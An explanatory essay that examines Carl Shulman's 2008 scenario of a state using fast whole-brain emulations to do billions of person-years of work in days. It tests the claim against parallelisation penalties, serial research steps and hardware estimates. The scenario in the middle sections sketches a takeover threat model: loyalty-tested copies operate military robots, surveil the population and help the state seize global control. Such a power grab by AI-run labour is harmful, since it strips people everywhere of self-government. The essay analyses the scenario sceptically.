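# Fast emulated workers: could billions of person-years of labour remake research and industry within days?

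## The scenario and where it came from

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying the workings of a particular human brain into software, closely enough that the software can do that person's job. Nobody has built one for a human. The idea interests economists and forecasters because an employer who wanted more of these workers would only need more computers. In November 2008 Carl Shulman, later a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, took this idea much further in a blog comment. In his scenario, a state runs many emulations at thousands or millions of times human speed. They improve their own software, do billions of person-years of skilled work (a person-year is the work one person does in a year), build new infrastructure within days and extend the state's control over the planet. Some of those steps are much easier to believe than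 others. The scenario came out of an argument with an economist who expected a much less dramatic outcome.

### Scan, model, run

*Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), describes the idea in three steps. First, a machine scans one brain in fine detail. Researchers then turn the scan into a software model. The model needs a database of the brain's small parts and their connections, plus local rules for how each part changes state when signals reach it. Finally, a computer runs the model, connected to a real or simulated body so that it can sense and act.

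In principle, a brain could be emulated without anyone understanding how thinking works. In an essay in Extropy (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing why the program does what it does. The comparison depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is some level between atoms and the whole brain below which the details don't matter for behaviour. If no such level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

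An emulation also differs from an imitation because it reproduces the causes inside the brain and not only the output. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the diarist's style and opinions, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or would report that it had none. For an argument about labour, the relevant test is what Sandberg and Bostrom call "social role-fit", which means that the software can perform all the tasks of some normal human job. Software could pass this test whether or not it had any experiences.

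The technology is a long way from that. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit fly brains, but no method yet records every neuron's individual spikes across a whole brain in any animal, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the most advanced model of a whole organism is a roundworm that can crawl but cannot learn, because the strengths of its connections never change. In March 2026 the head of the company Eon Systems seemed to confirm that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In response, Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and tests of success. After a new wave of virtual flies in September, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

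The missing ability to learn matters a great deal here. The memo estimates that a human emulation with frozen connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Shulman's workers do a lot of studying, which such an emulation could not do.

Suppose, though, that somebody has an emulation that does learn. The owner has a file and a program that runs it, and most of the unusual economics follows from that. The owner can create a second worker by loading the same file on a second machine. The two start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that such copies need no childhood or training, so their number could grow as fast as factories made hardware for them, if someone paid.

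An owner could also pay for an emulation to run faster. An emulation's speed-up is the number of hours of thinking it does per hour on the clock, and subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it. Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* calls an emulation with a speed-up of 1,000 a "kilo-em", and says that hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to speed over a wide range. If so, about the same hardware could run either one worker at a thousandfold speed-up or a thousand workers in real time.

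The owner can also save a worker's state, stop the program and start it again later. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an employer might save an emulation when it is rested and sharp, start a new copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour or so, but it would require deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds, who would have to be willing.

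Restoring workers to an old saved state is a drawback on longer jobs, because they lose everything they have learned since. This could matter because, as Hanson had suggested, an emulation might go mad in some unknown way or stop being able to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. At a millionfold speed-up, a thousand subjective years pass in under nine hours.

### Older versions of the idea

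Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the idea that fast artificial researchers might speed up their own progress, the "speed explosion", to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote in 1996. In this version, computer speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has passed every finite level. Chalmers notes that physics would stop the process somewhere, and that Yudkowsky later dropped the estimate. The series also makes the strong assumption that everything involved in making a faster chip, including the chip factory,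 speeds up along with the designers. Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion from the better-known intelligence explosion of the statistician I. J. Good, in which machines design cleverer machines, since either could happen without the other. Solomonoff also considered a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, Chalmers adds. Hanson's essay in Extropy considered both the speed and the number of emulated people, though mainly to ask what would happen to wages, which it concluded would fall until values or bare subsistence stopped them. The essay was cautious about speed because most learning in most jobs comes from working beside colleagues. While those colleagues and the processes they manage still run at human pace, Hanson wrote, a very fast worker may not be worth the hardware.

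### "Emulations Go Foom"

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. They called this "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts with a selection of the comments. On 22 November 2008 Hanson took up brain emulation, the kind of machine intelligence he felt he understood best, and described its arrival as if writing business history.

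In Hanson's scenario, nobody funds an attempt at emulation while a one-in-a-hundred chance of success costs a trillion dollars, even if society would come out ahead, because there are "just too many smart-looking idiots making crazy claims around". When the price of such a chance falls below a billion dollars, dozens of groups try, and most fail within a decade. Eventually one project produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, though very expensive to run, and the news brings enormous investment to its rivals. Hanson doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead, because he could not imagine many different ways of doing the job.

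The leader's main task is then to make emulations cheaper. Hanson expected engineers to reduce costs by several orders of magnitude easily, by taking shortcuts and checking that the emulation stayed sane. Further savings would be much harder. A few insights would bring large gains, but most of the progress would come from many small improvements. Sales start when a copy costs well below the speed-adjusted wage of some profession whose members are available to scan. Even then, regulators have to approve the product and workplaces have to reorganise around it, which might take months or years. Information leaks between projects throughout, so the first team to make an emulation may not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell may not reach the lowest costs.

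The result is a much faster economy with many owners. Fast emulations work on priority problems such as computer chips and the emulation software. Growth speeds up and then settles at a new, higher rate, as it did after the arrival of farming and then of industry. The leading firm makes trillions. A leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, and Hanson thought that was about the limit unless there were a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

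His main precedent was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s to make itself more productive. Engelbart foresaw where computing was going better than almost anyone, but the team still lost most of its funding and broke up. This is decent evidence that good tools alone don't let a small group get far ahead of everyone else. It is weaker evidence about emulations, because none of Engelbart's tools could turn a team of dozens into a team of millions.

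### Shulman's answer

Shulman's replies start from that difference. In the first, he imagines a private project that scans people with relevant expertise and a common ideology. The project once hired from a pool of thousands of experts, but now it has millions of workers who begin with exactly the same aims, and it buys up computers in several countries to run them. He wrote that copying one person is an easy way to build a cartel, one of the two things Hanson had said a leader would need.

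The next reply adapts Hanson's line about Britain by putting a government in charge. The state tests its emulations for loyalty and turns its server farms over to them. Some copies operate military robots and others watch the human population, which makes rebellion impossible. A foreign attack would mean nuclear war, as it would today. Other copies do research, with "a thousandfold or millionfold speedup". The scenario is known for the next step, in which the emulations use "billions of person-years of highly intelligent labor" to get new infrastructure running "after a period of days". They then take over the rest of the planet.

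Taken apart, the passage has six links:

1. A state controls a large fraction of the world's computing hardware and develops emulation through a crash programme like the Manhattan Project.
2. It scans only people whom it has picked for intelligence, expertise and loyalty. It tests the copies exhaustively, and it keeps returning them to saved states so that their values do not drift.
3. Emulations learn what they need at very high speed, and the state then splits them into many copies that put the knowledge to use.
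4. The copies do research on emulation itself. The same computers can then support more workers or faster ones, who do more research.
5. All this labour produces new infrastructure in days.
6. The state uses its lead to take control of everyone else and becomes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power at the top level of the world that can prevent any challenge to itself.

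Shulman stipulates the hardware and the loyal staff. Learning and software research are largely thinking, which a high speed-up shortens, at least until somebody has to wait for an experiment. Infrastructure, however, has to be built in ordinary physical time. "Days" refers only to this infrastructure step, and the comment doesn't specify what the emulations build, which machines they use, or when the days start. If this step failed and the others succeeded, the state would have an extraordinary research staff but about as many factories as before.

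Another comment by Shulman that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint may show what he had in mind. In it he mentions a fully automated manufacturing base that works at the scale of molecules and doubles in size in well under a week. That would make "days" much less strange, but it would require a second technology that does not exist. He also asks what a person could do after studying for a hundred years in eight hours of clock time, then splitting into a million copies at a thousandfold speed-up. Fitting a century into eight hours takes a speed-up of about 110,000, so the range from a thousand to a million was deliberate. However, Shulman did not argue for that range there or estimate what hardware it would take.

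It would be unfair to judge the passage as a forecast, because it is only a few paragraphs in a comment thread, with no dates, probabilities or count of copies. Shulman went further in a guest post the same day, where he turned the self-improvement step into a small equation. He may not have expected emulations to arrive before other kinds of AI. In the later LessWrong discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a commenter who appears to be Shulman wrote that they probably would not.

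The passage was meant to counter Hanson's view that no leader could get very far ahead by showing what a leader could do. Hanson compared the comments to "crazy paranoid rants" and denied that this technology favoured a single winner more than other cost-cutting technologies do. Shulman replied that he was not saying that peace was impossible. He wrote that in an arms race for such a prize, the world can either rely on treaties backed by inspection or trust the motives of whoever is in front, and he preferred treaties. He wanted governments to develop emulation in a "transparent and coordinated way" because of this danger.

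His 2010 paper suggested using saved states for that purpose too. Two governments that distrusted each other could staff joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. To ease each government's fear that inspectors would carry its secrets home, the teams could be limited to short public messages and the inspectors regularly returned to a saved state.

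## What a billion person-years means: speed multiplied by copies

Shulman's "billions of person-years" comes from multiplying three numbers:

person-years = copies × speed-up × years on the clock

A hundred million copies running in real time would take ten years to do a billion person-years of work, but Shulman's state has only days. To finish in three days, or about 0.0082 of a year, it would need as much labour as 120 billion people working in real time, about fifteen times the world's population. About 120 million copies could do the work at a thousandfold speed-up, or about 120,000 at a millionfold speed-up.

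Shulman's other example in the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint involves much less labour. One emulation studies for a century, which adds only a hundred person-years, and is then split into a million copies. The copies work for a month at a thousandfold speed-up, which comes to about 83 million person-years, or roughly two million careers. They would need a full year to reach a billion person-years. To do it in three days, the state would need about 120 times as many copies, or would have to run them about 120 times faster.

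### Serial steps

Extra copies and extra speed can add the same number of person-years, but speed finishes the work much sooner when some steps have to wait for the one before. Suppose a research problem takes a thousand such steps, each a week's work for one person. One researcher would need about nineteen years, and so would a thousand researchers, because only one of them could work at a time. One emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would need a week.

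Extra speed therefore helps with any kind of thinking, but extra copies help only with work that people can divide up. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the scarce resource "serial causal depth", meaning room for events to happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He points out that Intel did not double its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast, and infers that the company expected its best discoveries to depend on earlier ones it had not yet made. Shulman, who read a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

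Yudkowsky's other evidence is that most laboratories close at night. He argues that if equipment set the pace of research, its owners would run it around the clock, as astronomers do with their telescopes. This is a good reason to think faster researchers would speed up most laboratories today. It doesn't show that they could speed them up a thousandfold, because running the equipment all night would only give them about three times as many hours with it.

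Yudkowsky still did not expect faster hardware to be a major continuing cause of an intelligence explosion. He thought better algorithms would matter more, partly because the serial speed of computer chips had barely risen since 2004.

### The parallelisation penalty

Most work is neither a pure chain of steps nor perfectly divisible. Economists often handle this with an exponent, lambda (λ), which is at most 1:

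effective labour = speed-up × copies^λ

Doubling the staff doubles the useful work if λ is 1, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the work takes four times the staff. This parallelisation penalty, which economists also call the "stepping on toes" effect, arises because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Speed has no exponent here because one fast worker has no colleagues to duplicate or obstruct.

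A large team of 120 million copies at a thousandfold speed-up and a fast team of 120,000 copies at a millionfold speed-up each supply a billion person-years in three days. The table shows how many real-time workers would get as much done as each team if none of their effort overlapped.

| λ | Large team | Fast team | Advantage of the fast team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 billion | 120 billion | none |
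| 0.75 | 1.1 billion | 6.4 billion | 5.6 times |
| 0.6 | 70 million | 1.1 billion | 16 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 million | 110 million | 63 times |
| 0.2 | 41,000 | 10 million | 250 times |

So even a mild penalty makes the person-year total a poor guide to what a workforce can do. The bottom row is hard to take literally, though, because it implies that 120 million people achieve no more than 41 people whose work never overlapped. An exponent that fits a doubling of a country's research staff may be badly wrong for a millionfold increase.

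Published estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the existing studies and found an average of only about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by the number of workers, which is closer to counting copies. A table of older studies in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values from 0.10 to 0.85. Porter and Stern alone produced estimates from 0.20 to 0.85 by using different models.

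These studies are limited partly by what they measure. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), they typically use research spending or the number of full-time researchers as the input, and often the number of patents as the output. A patent count is a rough measure of progress at best, and it is little help in estimating how fast a project could finish if its staff grew overnight.

Forecasters tend to assume milder penalties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.75. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a middle value of 0.6 for AI research. At 0.6, thirty times as many researchers count as about 7.7 times as much labour, while researchers who think thirty times faster count as thirty times as much. Once their model also allows for a shortage of computing power for experiments, the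 extra researchers speed up progress 2.8 times and the faster ones 5.5 times. In a discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), a commenter uses 0.4 as about the harshest penalty they had heard of, although Sequeira and Neves's average is harsher, at 0.2.

The numbers also don't always refer to the same thing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies λ to labour and computing power together, so its λ would also cover experiments that duplicate each other.

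A deeper problem is that it's hard to tell from history how much to blame crowding and how much to blame ideas getting harder to find. The number of researchers grew through the twentieth century while each one's contribution to growth shrank. Perhaps they were duplicating each other's work, or perhaps their predecessors had already made the easy discoveries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows that the more crowding we assume, the less ideas need to have become harder to find. An earlier estimate for the whole economy from 1930 to 2015 assumed no crowding (λ = 1) and put the exponent for ideas getting harder at 3.1. With some crowding (λ = 0.75), the same history gives an exponent of about 2.4.

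A graphene researcher gives an example of ideas getting harder to find in the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book. The discoverers of graphene put a sheet of it on a surface, attached some wires, took measurements and won a Nobel Prize. Some years later, a publishable experiment meant stacking two clean sheets with an insulator between them, attaching wires in exact places and then destroying the surface underneath. The work had become harder because the simple experiments had already been done, not because the field had more researchers. A state that added millions of copies in an afternoon would suffer from crowding immediately, but ideas would get harder to find only as the copies made progress.

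### Would copies work together better than people?

Yudkowsky thought human research gains remarkably little from extra people. He had the impression that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite the huge growth in the number of scientists. He admitted that he was judging most fields as a distant outsider.

Yudkowsky also used a chess game as evidence. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and agreed that this weakened the evidence a lot.

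The reason the numbers helped so little matters for Shulman's scenario. If the best discoveries come in sequence, millions of emulations would have the same problem as millions of people. Yudkowsky mostly blamed human limitations instead. Kasparov's opponents had to explain their ideas in words, and the strongest player among them could not pass on that skill to the others. Scientists compete for the attention of a few funders and may cling to old theories until they retire. Emulations could avoid some of this, because the state could fill the whole team with copies of its best player.

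Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, expects a large one-time improvement when researchers can start from an identical state, since nobody has to spend years training newcomers. Trammell was writing about AI systems, but the argument also applies to emulations. Trammell also warns that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* worries that a thousand research groups might produce the same twenty insights fifty times.

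I think this is a real weakness in Shulman's plan.

The state scans only people whose loyalty it trusts, and the fewer people it scans, the more alike its researchers will be. Having copies of the same person study different subjects would help, but they would still share that person's habits of thought.

Trammell's main point is that under a power law like copies^λ, with any λ above zero, enough researchers could make progress as fast as you like. In his example of a factory that makes robots, however many of today's engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because someone has to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. Trammell's model limits how many researchers a field can use at once, and the limit rises only as people invent better ways to divide and recombine the work.

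Suppose, for illustration, that a project could use only 100,000 workers at a time. The fast team of 120,000 would lose about a sixth of its labour, while the large team of 120 million would lose more than 99.9 per cent, leaving less than a million usable person-years out of its billion. Nobody knows where the real limit is. Trammell writes that the question "has barely been studied", and proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

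### Learn once, then copy

The person-year total understates what emulations could do in one respect. Educating a million human specialists for twenty years each takes 20 million person-years. A state with emulations could educate one person for twenty years and then make a million copies, who could use all their time to apply what they know.

The studying is serial, however. Twenty years of it takes about ten minutes at a millionfold speed-up but about a week at a thousandfold, which is longer than the three days. The state could have different emulations study different subjects at the same time, but then no single copy would know everything, and Shulman's comments don't include a way to merge copies. At a thousandfold speed-up, the plan works best if the people the state scans are already experts.

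Saved states would also help. Shulman's 2010 paper expected a severalfold gain from them, much of which would come from longer hours. A person who works forty hours a week for fifty weeks puts in 2,000 hours, but a year has almost 8,800, so a workforce that worked around the clock would do more than four times as much. Fewer lapses of attention and less boredom would add to that. If a job took too long to finish while the worker was fresh, the employer could let an emulation learn the background, save it again, and use copies of the new state for each part of the job.

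A fourfold gain would reduce the large team from 120 million copies to 30 million, but Shulman noted that it might happen only once. He expected more from experiments on teaching, in which an employer trains thousands or millions of copies in different ways, tests them all and starts the next round from the best. Those gains could accumulate, but the paper doesn't estimate their size, and each round would take as long as the training it tested.

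### What speed costs

If speed were much more expensive than copies, an owner might prefer the large team anyway. Grace (2015) explains Hanson's reasoning about this in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. An emulation needs computing power to think and memory to store the contents of its brain. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory. Each subjective year therefore costs a fixed amount for computing, plus an amount for memory that falls as the speed rises.

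Slowing an emulation down saves money until memory becomes the main expense. Using hardware prices at the time, Hanson estimated that this would happen at about one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. Even at the top of that range, where memory and computing cost the same at a millionth of human speed, memory would cost only about a millionth as much as computing at human speed. The large team needs a thousand times as much memory as the fast team, but on these figures that hardly affects the total cost.

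The two teams would then cost about the same to run, so an owner with research to do should buy as much speed as the hardware can deliver. But a worker who spends most of the day waiting for slower people or equipment would waste that speed.

### Whether a faster mind gets further

Bostrom calls a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster, a "speed superintelligence". *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from his 2014 book in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The second figure is about right, since eight hours at a millionfold speed-up is a little over 900 years.

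Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence from a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds, and from a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that no human can do in practice. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind should be able to do anything a comparable group can. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together find it only slightly sooner than one person would. A group may still have an advantage if its members have different knowledge and approaches.

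But a faster mind might only reach the limits of its ability sooner. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called speed alone "weak superhumanity" and asked of a dog's mind run very fast, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) playfully argues that even uploaded dogs could simulate a human genius if they ran fast enough. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation by following simple rules, including the computation that a cleverer mind performs, and dogs could do the same. Bostrom's recipe is to train twenty poodles to perform the basic operations of a computer, upload them, and take a majority vote in case one gets bored.

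Yudkowsky gave a good reply to this in a 2013 paper. Someone who will never understand linear algebra could, given unlimited time, simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on a very long paper tape. The understanding would be on the tape, and the person would still not understand linear algebra. Bostrom's recipe also requires somebody to already have the program for the cleverer mind, and they could run that program directly, without using poodles.

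How much this matters depends on the job. Shulman's workers are copies of capable experts, and speed should help a lot with much of their work, such as making software more efficient, because human experts already make progress on it. If a problem needs an idea that none of the people scanned could ever have, more subjective centuries won't solve it directly, although the emulations might still build or train a better mind that could.

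Extreme speed also ages the workers. In three days, each member of the large team lives through about eight years, and each member of the fast team about 8,200. Hanson thought an emulation might stop being able to learn well before that, after a few hundred or few thousand years. Vinge expected a mind of fixed capacity to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand. The state could replace each fast worker with a fresh copy every subjective century, or about once an hour, and have the new copy read its predecessor's notes. If catching up took twenty years out of every hundred, the fast team would lose a fifth of its labour. With λ at 0.6, it would still get about thirteen times as much done as the large team.

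## How fast and how many: the hardware an emulation needs

To reach a billion person-years in three days, Shulman's state needs the equivalent of about 120 billion real-time workers. Hanson has argued that emulations could run a million times faster than people. A 2026 estimate based on today's AI chips is that emulations could run at about five times human speed at most, and that all the world's chips could support about 2,000 of them. The speed estimates differ so much mainly because Hanson considered how fast electronic circuits can be, while the newer estimate is based on what present-day computers could do with a program this large.

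### The case for a millionfold speed-up

Hanson compares the parts of a brain with the parts of a computer in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. On a circuit board they travel at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster. So if signal delays were the only limit, an emulation in a brain-sized machine could run at least a million times faster than the brain, and one in a smaller machine could run faster still.

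A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits Hanson knew of could switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. A program that needed 10,000 of these switching cycles to work out one firing would finish in 15 billionths of a second, about 1.3 million times faster than the neuron. Quite complex programs can run in 10,000 cycles if many of their parts run at once, so Hanson concludes that speed-ups of at least a million times seem feasible.

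This depends on energy and cooling being cheap enough for owners to use such fast circuits. Ordinary processors are much slower. A large chip typically runs at two billion cycles a second, so 10,000 cycles take five microseconds (millionths of a second), and the same calculation gives a speed-up of only 4,000.

The calculation also covers only one neuron, but a human brain has 86 billion. They could all run at that speed only if each had its own circuits, so that none had to wait for a turn. Physics doesn't rule out such a machine, but it would be very different from a data centre, where each chip would have to simulate millions of neurons in turn.

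### How much computing a brain needs

The hardware needed to run an emulation depends on how much biological detail the emulation has to include, which nobody knows. As Zanichelli and colleagues note, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, a factor of a million billion.

Most published figures are low. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ operations a second and gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ for the literature. The low end counts only the spikes that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists an estimate of under 10¹⁵ by Drexler, who compared narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks. But he was estimating the computing needed to do the brain's work, and copying the way a particular brain does it could take far more. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* likewise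 offers its figure as a unit of comparison, not as enough computing to reproduce a mind.

Zanichelli and colleagues work upwards from the biology instead, using two model brains. The simpler one treats each neuron as a leaky container that fills with incoming current, and the neuron fires when the level reaches a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five connected compartments and tracks the flow of ions through each. Its synapses also become stronger or weaker for a short time after use.

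The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition uses the report's data to estimate that the detailed model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The computer updates the whole model 10,000 times per second of brain time, or once every 0.1 milliseconds. Each neuron needs about 345 operations per update, which comes to 3 × 10¹⁷ a second for all the neurons together. Each synapse needs only about eight, but there are 170 trillion synapses, so they account for 98 per cent of the total.

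Even the detailed model may be too simple, because it leaves out the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions, non-neuronal cells, and the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories. The memo adds the synaptic changes, which an emulation would need in order to learn, and estimates that they would roughly double the computing required.

### From operations to chips

The memo counts hardware in H100-equivalents, where one is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Much of an H100's advertised speed comes from circuits that multiply large tables of numbers, which is what AI models mostly do. Brain simulation can't use those circuits because its calculations are scattered and irregular. The rest of the chip does about 67 trillion operations a second, so 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second would take about 209,000 chips.

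That would be enough only if the data arrived in time. A chip has to fetch a synapse's state from memory before updating it. Fetching 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second would take the full memory bandwidth of about nine million H100s. The memo assumes that better organisation would reduce this to between 400,000 and a million chips.

Nearly all of those updates are unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second and in most steps nothing happens at a given synapse. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, working out in a single calculation how its state has changed since the previous spike. At one spike a second, this reduces the work per synapse by a factor of about 800. The total work falls by a factor of only about 44, because the neurons still need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

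After that, the main problem is storage. The computer has to keep every synapse in fast memory, even when it is inactive, which takes about 3.5 million gigabytes with long-term learning included. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs about 40,000 of them. The memo's central figure of 20,000 assumes engineers can also delete many of the weakest synapses, and its optimistic figure of 10,000 assumes they can delete most of them. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after such deletions.

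These numbers are rough for other reasons too. An AI model helped with the memo's calculations and wrote most of the appendix that contains them. The largest unknown is the overhead of sending spikes between thousands of chips, since published tests of the event-driven method used only one chip. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons also estimates about 20,000 chips, but for a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons. Schons expects even that simulation to run slowly, because the chips would spend most of their time moving data.

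The memo's result also conflicts with Hanson's view that memory costs almost nothing compared with computing. In the memo's design, memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, and those chips have more computing power than it uses at real-time speed. A faster emulation needs no more memory, as Grace explained, so the owner could run it a few times faster than real time at almost no extra cost.

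### The limit of about five times

The memo's argument for a speed limit starts from the 0.1-millisecond step. At real-time speed, the computer has 100 microseconds for each step. At five times real time it has 20, and at ten times it has 10. Every chip has to finish its calculations and exchange spikes with the others before any chip can start the next step.

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons. At 345 operations per neuron, each chip must do about 1.5 billion operations per step, which takes an H100 about 11 microseconds using lower-precision numbers. At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for synapses and communication. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron calculations alone. At a hundred times, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel between two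 chips and back.

| Speed-up | Time for each step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds |
| 100 | 1 microsecond |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 microseconds |

In the last row, light itself could travel only about three centimetres during a step.

However, the limit of five times real time applies only to an emulation that uses the fewest possible chips. With 200,000 chips, each would simulate a tenth as many neurons and could finish its calculations in about 1.1 microseconds. If messages took another microsecond or two, the emulation might run at several tens of times real time. It would need ten times as many chips, but each would still do about as much useful work as before.

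The chips may not need to wait for each other at every step, either. By Hanson's figure for the fastest nerve fibres, a signal takes about 0.8 milliseconds, or eight steps, to cross ten centimetres of brain. A chip that simulates the back of the brain could therefore work for eight steps before it needed new signals from the front. Neighbouring regions would still need to communicate more often, and dividing the brain into smaller pieces would increase this traffic. So a hundredfold speed-up may well be possible with chips like today's, but nobody has shown how they could reach a thousandfold.

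Shulman's plan for learning would not work at a fivefold speed-up, because the century of study that he fitted into eight hours would take twenty years. Each copy would have fifteen days of thinking time in three days, so the state would need 24 billion copies to supply the same number of person-years. With the parallelisation exponent λ at 0.6, those copies would get about an eighth as much done as the 120 million copies at a thousandfold speed-up.

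### What researchers have actually run

The largest brain simulations run much slower than real time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes the platform that researchers at Fudan University in China used to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics chips. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons reports that the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time, which would take around ten hours at the slowest speed. To run a thousand times faster than real time, the same simulation would have to run about 120,000 times faster than that slowest speed.

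The neurons were also much simpler than those in the detailed model. They averaged about 600 synapses each, which Schons says is five to ten times too few. The researchers guessed the wiring from one author's MRI brain scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled that person's brain scans, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But each point in such a scan averages over a huge number of neurons, so many different wiring diagrams could have matched the scans about as well. The simulation is good evidence of what computers can handle, but it has very little to do with reproducing a person.

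Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a simulation of the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. A Japanese team modelled 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses on 82,944 nodes of the K supercomputer. The model reproduced a reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene, but it ran 578 times slower than real time.

In both cases, the number of neurons makes the simulation sound more impressive than it is, because synapses account for most of the computation and memory. The Fudan simulation had 47.8 trillion synapses, a little over a quarter of the memo's figure for a human brain. *Digital Twin Brain* attributes the simulation's slowness to memory and communication rather than a lack of raw computing power, which agrees with the memo's analysis.

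### How far the world's chips would go

The memo uses forecasts made for the scenario *AI 2027*, which put the world's stock of AI chips at about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. At 20,000 per emulation, that is enough for 2,000 emulations. Running at five times real time, they would together do 10,000 person-years of work a year, or about 82 in three days, and would take 100,000 years to do a billion.

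The next table shows what would happen if emulations needed less computing. This simple calculation ignores memory and assumes that each chip performs 67 trillion operations a second and that the state has every AI chip in the world.

| Operations a second per emulation | Chips per emulation | Real-time workers on 40 million chips | Shortfall from 120 billion | Years to do a billion person-years |
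|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 150,000 | 270 | 450 million times | 3.7 million |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4,500 | 9,000 | 13 million times | 110,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 15 | 2.7 million | 45,000 times | 370 |

The bottom row uses 10¹⁵ operations a second, the lowest figure common in the literature. The memo quotes it as the central estimate from Carlsmith's 2020 study for Open Philanthropy. If such an emulation could also use the parts of the chip designed for AI, each H100 could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and run one worker. The world would then have 40 million workers, who would take 25 years to do a billion person-years of work.

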